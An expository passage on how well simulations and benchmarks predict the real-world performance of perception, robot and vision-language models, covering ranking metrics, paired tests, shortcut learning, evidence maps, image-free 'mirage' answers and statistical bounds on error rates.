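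Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It penalises a simulator that gets the order right but whose scores follow a curve instead of a line. And if the systems are about equally good in reality, small random differences between them can change it drastically. Li and colleagues added a second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Whenever the simulator puts two systems in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores. Each system keeps its largest violation, and the measure averages these over the N systems:

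MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator reverses the real order of i and j, and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 0. Swapping two systems that are nearly equal in reality adds little, while swapping a good one with a bad one adds a lot.

Take four hypothetical flood models, scored by the share of scenes they get right:

| Model | Simulated score | Real score | Largest violation |
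|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.30 (against B) |
| B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.30 (against A) |
| C | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.10 (against A or D) |
| D | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 (against A) |

All four models look excellent in simulation, but a council that bought the one with the best simulated score would get the one with the worst real score. In percentage points, the simulated scores differ from their average by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the real scores differ from theirs by −15, 15, −5 and 5. The products of the paired differences add up to −20. The squared differences add up to 5 for the simulated scores and 500 for the real ones, so SRCC = −20 / √(5 × 500) = −0.4. MMRV is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.225.

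Suppose a second simulator gives the same models 0.45, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55. Its SRCC is 1 and its MMRV is 0, yet its scores are 15 to 30 percentage points too low. The council could use it to choose the best model, but if it required 65%, all four would fail in simulation, although only A falls short in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of error with the performance gap, the absolute difference between a system's expected performance in simulation and in reality. A tester who needs to know whether a system is good enough should look at this gap as well as the correlation. Researchers still commonly report SRCC and MMRV together, as in *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on building simulated scenes automatically.

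The navigation experiment produced a real example of the pattern in the table. With the simulator set up much as it had been for a public competition in 2019, eight of the nine models succeeded almost every time in simulation. On the real robot their success rates varied widely, and the SRCC was 0.18. The SRCC was higher, at 0.603, for a score that also rewards short paths, but models with similar scores in simulation could still differ greatly in reality. Three models scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 in simulation and 0.74, 0.58 and 0.61 in reality.

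Much of the trouble came from collisions. The virtual robot slid along walls when it hit them, and some models had learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot stops when it touches something. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the SRCC for success from 0.18 to 0.844. Of the 36 pairs, the number ranked in the wrong order by path score fell from nine to five.

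That improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the setting using the same real runs they used to calculate the new correlation. They didn't test it on a tenth model or in another room. But turning off sliding has an obvious physical justification, so the gain is unlikely to be just a lucky fit. Setting movement error to zero is odder, since real robots do move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of that imprecision was wrong.

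A standard benchmark can be an even worse predictor of real-world performance if it doesn't resemble the real task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation (SRCC) of −0.475 between scores on CortexBench, a collection of simulated tasks, and scores on real robots. The correlation was 0.895 when the simulated tasks were designed to match the real ones.

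### Two checks on robot arms

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger paired test of a simulator for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The researchers first replayed three recorded movements in the simulator and adjusted 14 friction and inertia settings until the virtual joints closely followed the real ones. They then built a virtual version of a bench in their laboratory and ran three models on seven tasks, under five visual and physical changes to the scene, which gave nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs.

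Runs could earn partial credit. To put an object in a container, for example, the arm has to reach it, grasp it, lift it, bring it close and get it inside, and each step is worth a fifth of the score. Sedlacek and colleagues report a strong correlation between real and simulated scores, both overall and for each change, and a low MMRV. Simulated scores were also close to the real ones in value, as well as in order.

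This is good evidence for the simulator, but it leaves some room for doubt. The correlation is calculated across tasks as well as models, so tasks that are easy in both simulation and the real world can raise it even if the simulator separates the models poorly. The reported significance (p < 0.001) only rules out the absence of any correlation. The paired runs also covered only five of the benchmark's 15 kinds of change, all visual or behavioural, and did not test rewording the instruction. The finding that rewording hurts the models badly therefore rests mainly on simulation, although Sedlacek and colleagues say that smaller real tests had shown many of the same failures. Matching scores also don't establish that a model used the same evidence in simulation and the real world.

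A simulator can match reality on one measure but not on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compares three models in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs per model in each setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of accident occurred in simulation and reality (in both, one model knocked over an object before opening a drawer), but their frequency in simulation didn't predict their frequency in reality. Chance may explain part of this, since 30 runs give only a rough estimate of how often something rare happens. For now, this simulator is useful for discovering ways an arm can cause harm, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how often they will occur.

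### Real streets and their copies

The navigation and arm studies test whole robots. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, looked at perception alone in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. To find out whether simulated pictures could replace real ones in testing a detector, they ran two ready-made vehicle detectors, one small and one large, on real street pictures and on simulated versions. Both detectors were trained on ordinary photographs.

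Their first source was KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe. Another group had already copied five of its scenes frame by frame in a game engine. The large detector had these average precision scores, with a predicted box counting as correct at an overlap (IoU) of just 0.25:

| Scene | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 |
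| Busy intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The easiest and hardest scenes in the simulator were also the easiest and hardest in the real world, and the correlation across the five scenes is about 0.90. The two detectors also ranked in the same order in simulation and reality for every scene, though the large one's advantage is unsurprising.

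The forest road shows what pairing adds statistically. An ordinary test, which treats the real and simulated frames as two separate groups, found no significant difference between 0.86 and 0.88 (p = 0.145). A paired test subtracts one score from the other in each frame and asks whether the average difference d̄ is too large to be chance:

t = d̄ / (S / √n)

where S is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of frames. A frame that is difficult in reality tends to be difficult in the copy too, so the subtraction removes much of the variation. The paired test found a clear difference (p < 0.001). But a difference of 0.02 is too small to matter for most purposes, so a significant result doesn't by itself mean that the simulator is bad.

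Some of the larger differences came from the labels. In the crowded urban scene, the large detector apparently made 3,028 false detections in the real pictures and 913 in the copies. Fokkinga and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that some of the "false" detections were partly hidden real cars that nobody had labelled. In the copies, the software had labelled even vehicles that a person could hardly see, and the detector missed 1,681 of 5,327 labelled vehicles, compared with 345 of 2,898 in the real pictures. The copies were also imperfect, and in one frame of the forest road, at least five cars are visible in the real picture but only three in the copy. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both the pictures and the labels.

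For their second test, Fokkinga and colleagues rebuilt an intersection in Eindhoven from aerial images and building models. They scattered virtual vehicles along its lanes and imitated four conditions that a real camera had recorded there. The large detector scored as follows:

| Condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
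| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In simulation, darkness seemed to be the problem and rain seemed harmless. In reality, darkness alone lowered the detector's score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. A developer who relied on the simulator would have worked on darkness when night rain was the bigger problem. The small detector showed the same pattern. Simulated scores were lower than real ones in all four conditions, so a simulator can underestimate performance overall and still fail to reveal a particular weakness. The size of the drop in night rain is uncertain because the real figures come from only 60 labelled frames per condition, all from one 15-minute video.

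Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to check a simulator without labelling real pictures. They compared how the detectors' confidence changed with a vehicle's distance from the camera in real and simulated pictures. The patterns usually differed, but a developer can't tell from this how far off the simulated scores are. They conclude that it is still hard to judge whether a simulation represents reality accurately, because the best available check needs the labelled real data that the simulation was supposed to replace. They see more promise in using simulation to find conditions that may be difficult and then collecting real pictures of those conditions.

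### When the reference is partly simulated

Weather forecasting has a similar problem with its reference measurement. Many AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with the output of a physics model. A reanalysis gives a value for every point on a regular grid, including places where nobody took a measurement, which makes it convenient for training and scoring. But where observations are sparse, its values depend heavily on the physics model.

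Let f be a forecast temperature, a the value in the reanalysis and s the reading at a weather station. The forecast's error at the station is then

f − s = (f − a) + (a − s)

Scoring against the reanalysis measures only the first term. In a hypothetical valley where cold air collects on a clear winter night, a station reads −6 °C, but the reanalysis gives −1 °C because its grid is too coarse to represent the valley. One AI model forecasts −1.5 °C and another −4 °C. The first model looks much better when scored against the reanalysis, with an error of 0.5 degrees to the second's 3, but the second is closer to the station reading, with an error of 2 degrees to the first's 4.5. A model that reproduced the reanalysis perfectly would still be 5 degrees too warm at the station.

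A weather station's thermometer measures the air at one spot, while a grid value represents a much larger area, so the two can differ even when both are right. Some station readings may also have been used to produce the reanalysis, and those aren't an independent check on it. The reanalysis is a reasonable reference for large weather patterns, but a claim about frost on a particular road needs readings from that road or somewhere very similar, preferably ones the reanalysis didn't use.

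### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in tests of automated driving, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these, 76% propose or examine ways to reduce the gap, and 94% report some form of validation or measurement. The quality of that evidence is harder to judge. Of the 103 studies that try to reduce the gap without measuring it, 45 compared simulation directly with reality, and 15 had no substantive evaluation.

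The reviewers sorted the measurements into four families:

- what the sensors and perception software output, such as detection accuracy;
- how the automated driver behaves, such as its speed and path;
- how the vehicle responds, such as its acceleration;
- safety outcomes, such as collisions.

Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three from all four. This matters because an error in a simulated picture affects a test only if it changes what the car does and that changes the verdict. More realistic pictures may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car brakes at the last moment. A study that measures only picture quality can't distinguish these cases. Even the 61 studies may not trace an error's effect from one stage to the next, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many do.

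The evidence has to fit the claim, so a study doesn't necessarily need all four kinds of measurement, and more real equipment doesn't necessarily make the evidence stronger. Recorded pictures can support a claim about detecting vehicles but not one about driving, because a recording stays the same whatever the car does, whereas on the road braking earlier changes what the camera sees next. At the ford, a set of still pictures would be a fair test of the roadside sign but a poor test of an automated car that drives into the water and pushes up a wave in front of its own camera.

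Scenes chosen because they are likely to cause failures can reveal defects, but they don't show how often those failures will happen in traffic. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may contain the same mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for more sets of paired runs, reported with the complete table of passes and fails and separate figures for routine scenes and scenes near the pass mark. They add that developers may have to repeat some of the comparisons after retraining the system, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle, because the earlier agreement with reality may no longer hold.

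## Is the system right for the right reasons?

A system can give the same answer in simulation and on the road but rely on different parts of the picture. It can also be right in both places by coincidence, like the model at the ford that estimated depth from the colour of the water. That model relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't tied to the state in the world.

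### X-rays from different sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using methods that show what influences a model's output. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed when tested in new hospitals. They attribute this to how developers had gathered the training data, which they say created a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts.

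In a hypothetical dataset, hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 900 of them from COVID patients, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 100 of them from COVID patients. A model that only recognises the hospital, perhaps from the lettering in a corner, can classify 1,800 of the 2,000 correctly by labelling every X-ray from A as COVID and every one from B as not. It will score about 90% again on new X-rays from A and B, but the lettering won't help it identify COVID patients at a third hospital.

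Testing in a third hospital is therefore a good idea, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it isn't enough, because a shortcut may work there too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Hospitals everywhere use them, so a model that relies on the tube to diagnose a collapsed lung can do well in many places. But it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

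Developers can check a dataset for some shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", classifiers that respond to one particular cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID images from the others, a model trained on the same images could use that cue too. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can only find cues that somebody thought to build a detective for.

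### How synthetic scenes plant new shortcuts

Mixing real and synthetic pictures can recreate the problem of the two hospitals. Suppose the developers of the ford system have photographs of shallow water but none of deep water, so they render the deep-water pictures. A model can then classify every training picture correctly by whether it looks rendered. A model that does this will also get a perfect score on a test set split off from the same mixture. At the ford, where every picture is a photograph, it will output "passable" even during a flood.

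The developers can avoid this by also rendering shallow water, so that a rendered look no longer predicts the answer. They could also check the mixture with shortcut detectives. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* sets up the same test with real and synthetic X-rays as the two classes.

A fully rendered set can contain shortcuts too. The software might darken water with depth according to a fixed formula, which would let a model read the depth from the colour more reliably than it ever could in a muddy stream. An image generator asked for a flooded road may add a dark sky because floods and dark skies often appeared together in its own training pictures. Domain randomisation breaks the links that the developers know about, but nobody randomises a link they haven't noticed. (An attacker can also plant a cue on purpose.)

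### Mapping the evidence behind an output

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether perception models rely on the same evidence in matching real and synthetic pictures. They call relying on the same evidence "mechanism parity".

The real pictures came from the KITTI street recordings. For every picture, ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart from a map of the scene's layout. The maps came from Virtual KITTI 2, a game-engine copy of the recordings, so the road and cars should be in the same places as in the real picture.

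Safaei and colleagues then ran three perception models on both pictures. One outputs a steering angle, another marks where the car can drive, and the third marks lane lines. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so any difference in the results had to come from the pictures.

To find the evidence behind an output, software searches for a small change to the picture x that would shift the output by a set amount. It looks for a changed picture x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

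J(x′) = (s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here s reduces the model's output to one number, such as the steering value or the average probability of "lane line", and s* is the original number moved by 0.1. The first term pulls the output towards this target. The second penalises changes to the pixels and the third abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, with w and λ setting the strength of these penalties. The software adjusts the picture in 60 or 80 small steps, then keeps the version closest to the original among those that produced at least 80% of the desired shift.

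The evidence map M(x) records how much the software changed each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels. Safaei and colleagues average the map over the cells of a 16 by 16 grid and then compare the real and synthetic maps:

DFF = (1/256) · Σₚ (M_real,ₚ − M_syn,ₚ)²

Decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) is the squared difference between the two maps in each cell p, averaged over all 256 cells. The name is slightly confusing because a lower value means a closer match.

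For example, a picture of a ford might have only four cells, showing sky, bank, open water and the waterline on a tyre. On the real picture the map is (0, 0, 0.02, 0.10), so the model relies mainly on the waterline. On the rendered picture it is (0, 0, 0.10, 0.02), so the model relies mainly on the open water. Even if the model outputs "impassable" both times, the distance between the two maps is (0.08² + 0.08²) / 4 = 0.0032.

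A second version of the measure is easier to interpret because it groups the cells by what they show and compares the average for each group. For example, poles, traffic lights and vegetation influenced the outputs less in the synthetic pictures than in the real ones.

### Same output, different evidence

The main test used 96 real pictures, each with ten synthetic counterparts, and three perception models, giving 2,880 cases. Safaei and colleagues ranked the cases in two ways. They first ranked them by how faithful they appeared, based on both the look of the picture and how well the outputs agreed. They then ranked them by how much the evidence maps differed. In 426 cases (14.8%), the synthetic picture ranked as faithful but the evidence differed strongly.

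If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of cases, or 389, would fall into this group by chance. Both rankings are also relative. The average agreement between real and synthetic outputs was only 0.12 out of 1 for lane lines, and one of the published examples of high apparent fidelity scores 0.20, so many of the 426 cases looked faithful only in comparison with the rest. The 14.8% figure is therefore not the share of good simulations that are misleading.

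Output agreement was almost no help in predicting evidence distance. If matching outputs were a sign of matching evidence, pairs with higher output agreement would have smaller distances, and the rank correlation would be strongly negative. In the main test, it was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 further pairs from two scenes that the generators had not trained on, it was −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02 respectively.

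Noise in the maps could also explain the weak correlation. Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second way of mapping evidence, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and again found a weak correlation between output agreement and evidence distance. But the distances from the two methods agreed well only for drivable area, with a rank correlation of 0.87. For steering and lane lines it was 0.13 and 0.11, so which pairs seem to have mismatched evidence depends largely on the method. The drivable-area result is therefore the most convincing of the three, though on the further pairs, pictures that looked more like their targets did tend to have closer evidence for this model (−0.41).

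### A model trained to read a patch

A measure of which evidence a model uses should change when the model relies on the wrong evidence. To test this, Safaei and colleagues made two altered copies of the steering model and added a small patch to the upper left of each picture. In the first copy's training pictures, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering angle and the road was uninformative, so the copy learned to use the patch. In the second copy's training pictures, the patch carried no information about the angle, so the copy had to keep using the road.

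On 60 new pictures, the researchers set the patch to encode the original model's output. Both copies now agreed with the original equally well (0.66 on the output measure), so comparing outputs could not have distinguished them, but their evidence maps differed. The patch-reading copy's map had 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as the patch's area would predict, compared with 0.7 times for the road-reading copy. The patch-reading copy's evidence distance from the original was also 2.1 times that of the road-reading copy.

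This is good evidence that the measure can detect a gross shortcut in a steering model. It is an easy case, though, because the patch sits in a corner where little road is visible. A similar construction didn't work for the other two perception models. The maps also reflect more than a model's learning. When the researchers replaced all the steering model's weights with random ones, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals.

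Safaei and colleagues also tried to use the distance to improve the generators. They trained one generator normally and guided the other nine with output agreement, the evidence distance, or the version that groups cells by content. None of the nine brought the evidence significantly closer than the ordinary one did, and the three guided by the steering model produced visibly broken scenes. An earlier study by some of the same researchers reported an improvement with a lighter adjustment, and they can't yet explain why the results differ. With 96 pairs, the test could also have missed a small benefit.

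All of these results come from single pictures in one collection, covering three scenes in the main test and two in the follow-up. The paper is a preprint submitted for publication. It presents the method as a way to choose which scenes to examine more closely, and says that a low distance isn't evidence of safety.

### Taking the picture away

A much simpler way to test whether a vision-language model's answer depends on the picture is to ask the question without the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and attached no pictures. The commercial models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, described details of the missing pictures without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The paper calls such an answer a mirage.

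They then gave four models the questions from six public benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. This sounds worse than it is, because somebody who guesses at random also gets some questions right. If c is the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer measure of what survives is

(accuracy without pictures − c) / (accuracy with pictures − c)

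For GPT-5.1, the published counts give these results on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | With pictures | Without pictures | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects, c = 25%) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine, c = 20%) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy, c = 20%) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing when it wasn't shown the pictures. That is still a serious problem for tests meant to measure visual understanding. The wording of some questions gives away the answer, and others may have been in the model's training data, because the benchmarks are public.

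Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the commercial models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This wasn't a fair comparison of medical skill, because the radiologists hadn't studied hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source. But the result shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers run a similar check before release, by training a model on the non-visual part of some test questions and seeing how well it answers the others. Testing an existing model without the images misses patterns that a model could learn later.

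Attempts to repair the benchmarks are harder to interpret. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without a picture, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of five-option questions, so luck alone would remove many sound questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what was left of MicroVQA, which is worse than random guessing, probably because the filter had kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering.

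The instructions also affect the results. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that there was no picture and that it should guess. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test whose basic prompt tells the model not to explain its answer and, where options are given, to reply with only a letter. A model that follows this instruction cannot point out that the picture is missing. A mirage rate therefore measures how a model behaves under a particular prompt, and newer models may behave differently.

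### Driving without a camera

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the camera images from a driving model's input raised the average error in its predicted path on recorded drives only from 31.1 to 33.3 cm, or 7.1%. The model still received the car's speed and its movements over the previous three seconds, and on most recorded roads a car that keeps moving as before ends up close to the right place.

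In an interactive simulator, removing the picture lowered the model's safety score by 14.6% on average. In one scenario, the model slowed for a stationary car ahead when it had the picture but drove on when it didn't. The average effect may understate how much vision matters for a competent driver, because this model collided in 76.6% of the scenarios even with the picture, so its performance had little room to fall. One way of scrambling the picture raised its score by 8%.

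Other driving systems depend heavily on their sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with all inputs, 29.8 without the camera picture and 2.6 with only the language input. Such a drop shows that the input affects the driving, but a model that has always had a picture may do badly whenever it is missing, which could explain part of the drop.

Changing the picture often reveals more than removing it. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear street scenes and asked six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On average, the models changed their answer in 29.2% of the pairs of clear and altered scenes. The least responsive model, Moondream 2B, changed 13.4% of its answers. It was also right on only 36.6% of questions about clear scenes, largely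 because it tended to answer "yes" whatever the picture showed.

Some questions have the same right answer in fog, so changing answers more often isn't always better. PaliGemma 3B changed its answers most often, in 39.3% of pairs, but was right on only 66.7% of the ordinary weather questions, while LLaVA-OV 8B changed its answers in 32.6% of pairs and was right on 78.3%. A better score would count a change only when the weather changes the right answer.

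### Using the picture and tracking the state

Developers can train a model to pass a blank-picture test without solving the whole problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that lowered the rate of mirages from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. Mirages disappeared when the picture was blank. Most of the remaining mirages occurred when the model received a real picture of the right kind but of the wrong subject, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when given the right picture.

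A model that gives the same answer with and without a picture hasn't necessarily ignored the picture. If the question already suggests the right answer, a model that looks carefully will give the same answer as one that doesn't look. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can tell from the output alone whether a model ignored a picture, so it compares answers with and without the picture and uses the result as a stand-in label. It reports that a simple classifier can recover this label from the model's internal activations, but that doesn't make the label more accurate.

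The ford's colour-reading model would pass most of these tests. Its output depends entirely on the picture, so withholding the picture would change it. An evidence map would highlight the water in both real and rendered scenes whether the model used the water's colour or its height against the marker post, because the two occupy many of the same pixels. To catch the fault, a tester would have to show the model deep, clear water. *RoentMod* (2025) does something comparable in medicine by editing real chest X-rays to produce different versions of the same patient's image. Its results suggest that advanced diagnostic models may be using shortcuts. Such edits need checking too, since a generator that adds a disease to an X-ray may also change the contrast.

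Testing a model on real pictures measures its error rate under the conditions in the test set, which none of these diagnostics can do. Safaei and colleagues, for instance, did not test whether pairs with a large evidence distance lead to more mistakes on the road. The diagnostics are most useful for deciding which conditions the test set should include. Once the council knows that its model relies on brown water, for example, it should find out whether there is a reservoir upstream.

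## How much real-world evidence is enough?

The number of real cases a tester needs depends mainly on how low an error rate the tester wants to claim. A few hundred pictures of deep water can support the claim that the ford's sign is wrong in fewer than one in a hundred such pictures. Far more evidence is needed to claim that an automated car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Simulation can replace some of the real cases, but only as far as its results match real ones scene by scene.

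### No failures in n trials

Suppose the council tests its flood model on n real pictures of deep water, and the model gets all of them right. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the model makes no errors on 300 pictures, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. With no errors on 3,000 pictures, the bound is about 0.1%. One error in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n.

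Independent trials are hard to collect. If the camera takes a picture every five minutes, a flood that lasts 25 hours yields 300 pictures, but they all show the same brown water and debris. A model that gets one right will probably get the others right too, so for a claim about floods in general they are closer to one trial than to 300. The ford is too deep on about fifteen days a year, so even if each of those days counted as a separate trial, the council would need twenty years to collect 300. It could add pictures from other fords, but then the bound would apply to the whole mix rather than to this ford, which may be the only one with a reservoir upstream.

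The bound also applies only to the version of the model that the council tested.

### Road deaths

In 2024, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its automated cars have a lower rate, a developer would need them to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than eleven years to cover that distance.

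Even a safer car would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were half the national one, the expected number of deaths in 250 million miles would be 1.5, and the chance of none would be only about 22%. A test that allows for some deaths requires even more miles.

Waymo, which has one of the largest driverless fleets, had driven 170 million miles without a human driver by the time of its flood recall, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, with a 13% chance of causing none. So even if Waymo had caused no deaths, we could only conclude that its rate is below about 1.8 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the national average. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers, whereas robotaxis mostly drive in cities.

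Developers can get an answer sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths. If a kind of crash happens a hundred times as often as a death, a developer needs about a hundredth of the miles to measure its rate. The same newspaper reports that Waymo's cars are, according to the company's data, 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, a developer has to assume that whatever prevents the common crashes also prevents the fatal ones. That assumption may not hold, because a car that is excellent at avoiding pedestrians may still drive into a flood.

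Road miles alone therefore can't settle the question before release. Developers have to combine them with other evidence, such as simulation, and keep monitoring the cars in use.

### When the reference is wrong

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the reference measurement is wrong in a share e of cases, and its errors are independent of the model's, the model and the reference disagree in a share

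d = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

of the test pictures. A perfect model would disagree with a reference that is wrong 1% of the time in 1% of cases. The tester can solve for p, but only with a good estimate of e:

p = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the flood model disagrees with the annotators on 1.5% of pictures, and the council knows only that the annotators' own error rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%. The model's error rate could be anything from 0 to about 1%. Checking ten times as many pictures would measure the disagreement rate more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow this range, because the remaining uncertainty is about the annotators' error rate.

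If the model and the annotators can make the same mistakes, the council can conclude only that the model's error rate (p) is at most its rate of disagreement with the annotators (d) plus the annotators' own error rate (e). If they agree on all 3,000 test pictures, the rule of 3/n puts their rate of disagreement below 0.1%. But if muddy water misleads the annotators in 2% of pictures, the model could be wrong in up to 2.1%.

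Testers often recheck the cases in which the model and the reference disagree. Fokkinga and colleagues found real cars among their detector's "false" detections this way, but such rechecks can't reveal errors that the model and the reference share. To find those, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the agreements with a better instrument, such as a gauge on the roadbed. By the 3/n rule, the council would need about 3,000 gauge readings, all confirming the shared answer, to show that fewer than 0.1% of the agreements are wrong. The gauge readings would then effectively be the test, and the annotators' labels would have saved little work.

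Deaths are fairly easy to count, so reference error matters less for the road-death calculation. It matters much more for claims about perception, where a developer may want to show an error rate of one in 100,000 using labels that are wrong one time in 100.

### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. For example, scientists have used it with human labels and computer-vision predictions to classify galaxies. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applies PPI to robots, with real trials as the reliable measurements and simulated trials as the predictions.

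The tester first runs the system in a large number of simulated scenes and calculates the average score. The tester then picks a smaller random sample of scenes, runs each one both in simulation and in reality, and uses the average difference between the paired scores to correct the simulated average:

estimate = average of N simulated scores + average of n differences (real − simulated)

In the earlier flood example of false confidence, the model passed 88 of the 100 paired scenes in simulation and 84 in reality. If it also passes 90% of 20,000 further simulated scenes, subtracting the 4-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 86% for its real-world pass rate. The simulator can be much too easy or much too hard without biasing this estimate, because the paired scenes measure the simulator's error and the correction removes it.

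A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. If the real and simulated scores differ unpredictably from scene to scene, the average difference is itself uncertain, and the correction may add more noise than the simulation removes. The tester can limit this noise by multiplying every simulated score by a weight β. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator.

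Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive how much the best weight helps. Compared with n real trials alone, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² · N / (N + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of real trials that would be equally precise without simulation. With 200 paired trials and 20,000 further simulated ones:

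| Correlation ρ | Variance factor | Real trials it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.911 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 0.752 | 266 |
| 0.8 | 0.366 | 546 |
| 0.95 | 0.106 | 1,879 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 20,000 simulated runs add about as much information as twenty more real ones. Running more simulations would help little. Even at a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited number would raise the total only from the equivalent of 546 real runs to 556, so after a certain point it makes sense to spend the money on a better simulator or more real trials.

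ρ compares one system's results across many scenes, while SRCC compares the scores of several systems. A simulator can rank ten systems perfectly and still be unable to predict which scenes any of them will fail on.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high ρ either. The simulated and real verdicts matched in 88 of the 100 paired flood scenes, but ρ is only 0.51. The model passes most scenes in both settings, so about 76 pairs would match by chance. With 20,000 further simulated scenes, those 100 real trials would provide about as much information as 135 real trials without simulation.

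### The sampling assumptions

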